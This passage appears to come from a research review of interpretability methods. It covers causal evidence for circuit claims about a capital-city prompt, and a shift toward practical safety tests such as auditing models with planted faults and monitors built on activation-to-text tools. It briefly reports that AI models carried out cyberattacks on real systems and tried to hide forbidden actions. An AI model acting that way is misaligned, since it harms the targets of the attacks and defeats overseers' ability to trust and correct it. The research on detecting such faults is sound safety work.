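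Mahale reported contradictory circuits for one behaviour of GPT-2, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside small invented networks. It affects the Dallas experiments less than a circuit that only reproduces an output, because they tested predictions about which other features and answers would change. The experiments rule out the explanation that the model uses only the shortcut, but they do not rule out every rival explanation that includes a Texas step.

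### Two proposals for matching claims to evidence

Two papers from 2026 set out what researchers can claim from such findings. Hu and colleagues separate four questions: whether information is present, whether the model uses it, what role a component plays, and how the roles fit together. They also ask which parts of an explanation stay the same in other conditions or models.

They support the distinctions with animal experiments. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect does not show what the silenced region does by itself. Setting a group of features to a negative value could mislead in the same way.

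Researchers may have to disturb several parts of a system at once to find out how they are organised. In one experiment, researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain region that mice use to plan movements, and its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time, which indicated that each side could restore the other. A comparable experiment on the Dallas prompt would block the Texas step alone, the shortcut alone, and then both, to see how far each can replace the other.

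Joshi and colleagues use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims into three levels by the evidence they need. An association shows that two things occur together. An intervention shows what happens on average when researchers change one of them. A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. For example, removing a circuit is an intervention, so a resulting change in behaviour does not show that the behaviour arises only in that circuit.

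Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, because researchers can rerun a network on the same input with one change, which they could never do with a patient. Joshi and colleagues accept that such a run can support a claim about that one case. Extending the claim to other prompts is much harder.

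Applied together, the two proposals support some readings of the Dallas graph more than others:

| Claim about the Dallas prompt | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Information about Texas is present | Features labelled "Texas" are active | Good, but only an association |
| The model uses that information | Swapping Texas for California changes the answer to "Sacramento" | Strong for this prompt |
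| Its role is to specify whose capital to name | The new answer is the capital of the substituted state | Good, though other questions about the state would test it better |
| The steps fit together as drawn | Suppressing one group mostly affects the groups that follow it | Partial, because the method guarantees some of these effects |
| The model generally finds capitals in this way | Swaps with a few other places also worked | Weak without a representative set of prompts |

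Birardi and Paulo's study adds some support for the last claim, because the same kinds of feature appeared in a different model and for all 50 states. The support would be stronger if they reported the success rate for the state group alone.

### The turn to practical tests

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. Over the previous year, the team had focused more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and was having more success translating activations into text.

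Lindsey also gave reasons that had less to do with how hard the original aim was. People can currently catch some problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, but this may work less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models had also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Some of Anthropic's monitors now rely on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

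Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recommends proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models as stand-ins for a larger safety problem.

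The main argument for practical tests is that a method can clearly fail them. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden fault and then see whether investigators find it more often with a tool than without it. The researchers know the right answer in advance, and an attractive diagram counts in the tool's favor only if it helps investigators find the fault. Researchers can also measure whether a tool is useful without first deciding which of several incompatible explanations is true.

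Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a test of this kind in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. In automated investigations of a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with these descriptions did better than agents without them. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful descriptions, and a fluent sentence may persuade a reader as easily as a picture. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

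A tool that finds faults planted by researchers may miss faults that arise in ordinary training. A tool may also work for reasons that its makers misunderstand. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal analysis is still necessary to predict when success on a proxy task will carry over to new conditions. An attribution graph might help someone find a fault even if half its arrows were wrong, so that success would support using the graph but would not show that the graph is accurate.

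Other researchers have become more optimistic about complete explanation. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a second model to untangle them. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements made 99 to 100% of the neurons in an image classifier's last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in InceptionV1. If this also holds for language models, graphs made from the original neurons would avoid a transcoder's errors. Researchers would still have to compare the neurons' labels with labels for random directions, since the top examples for random directions in BERT looked as coherent as those for its neurons.
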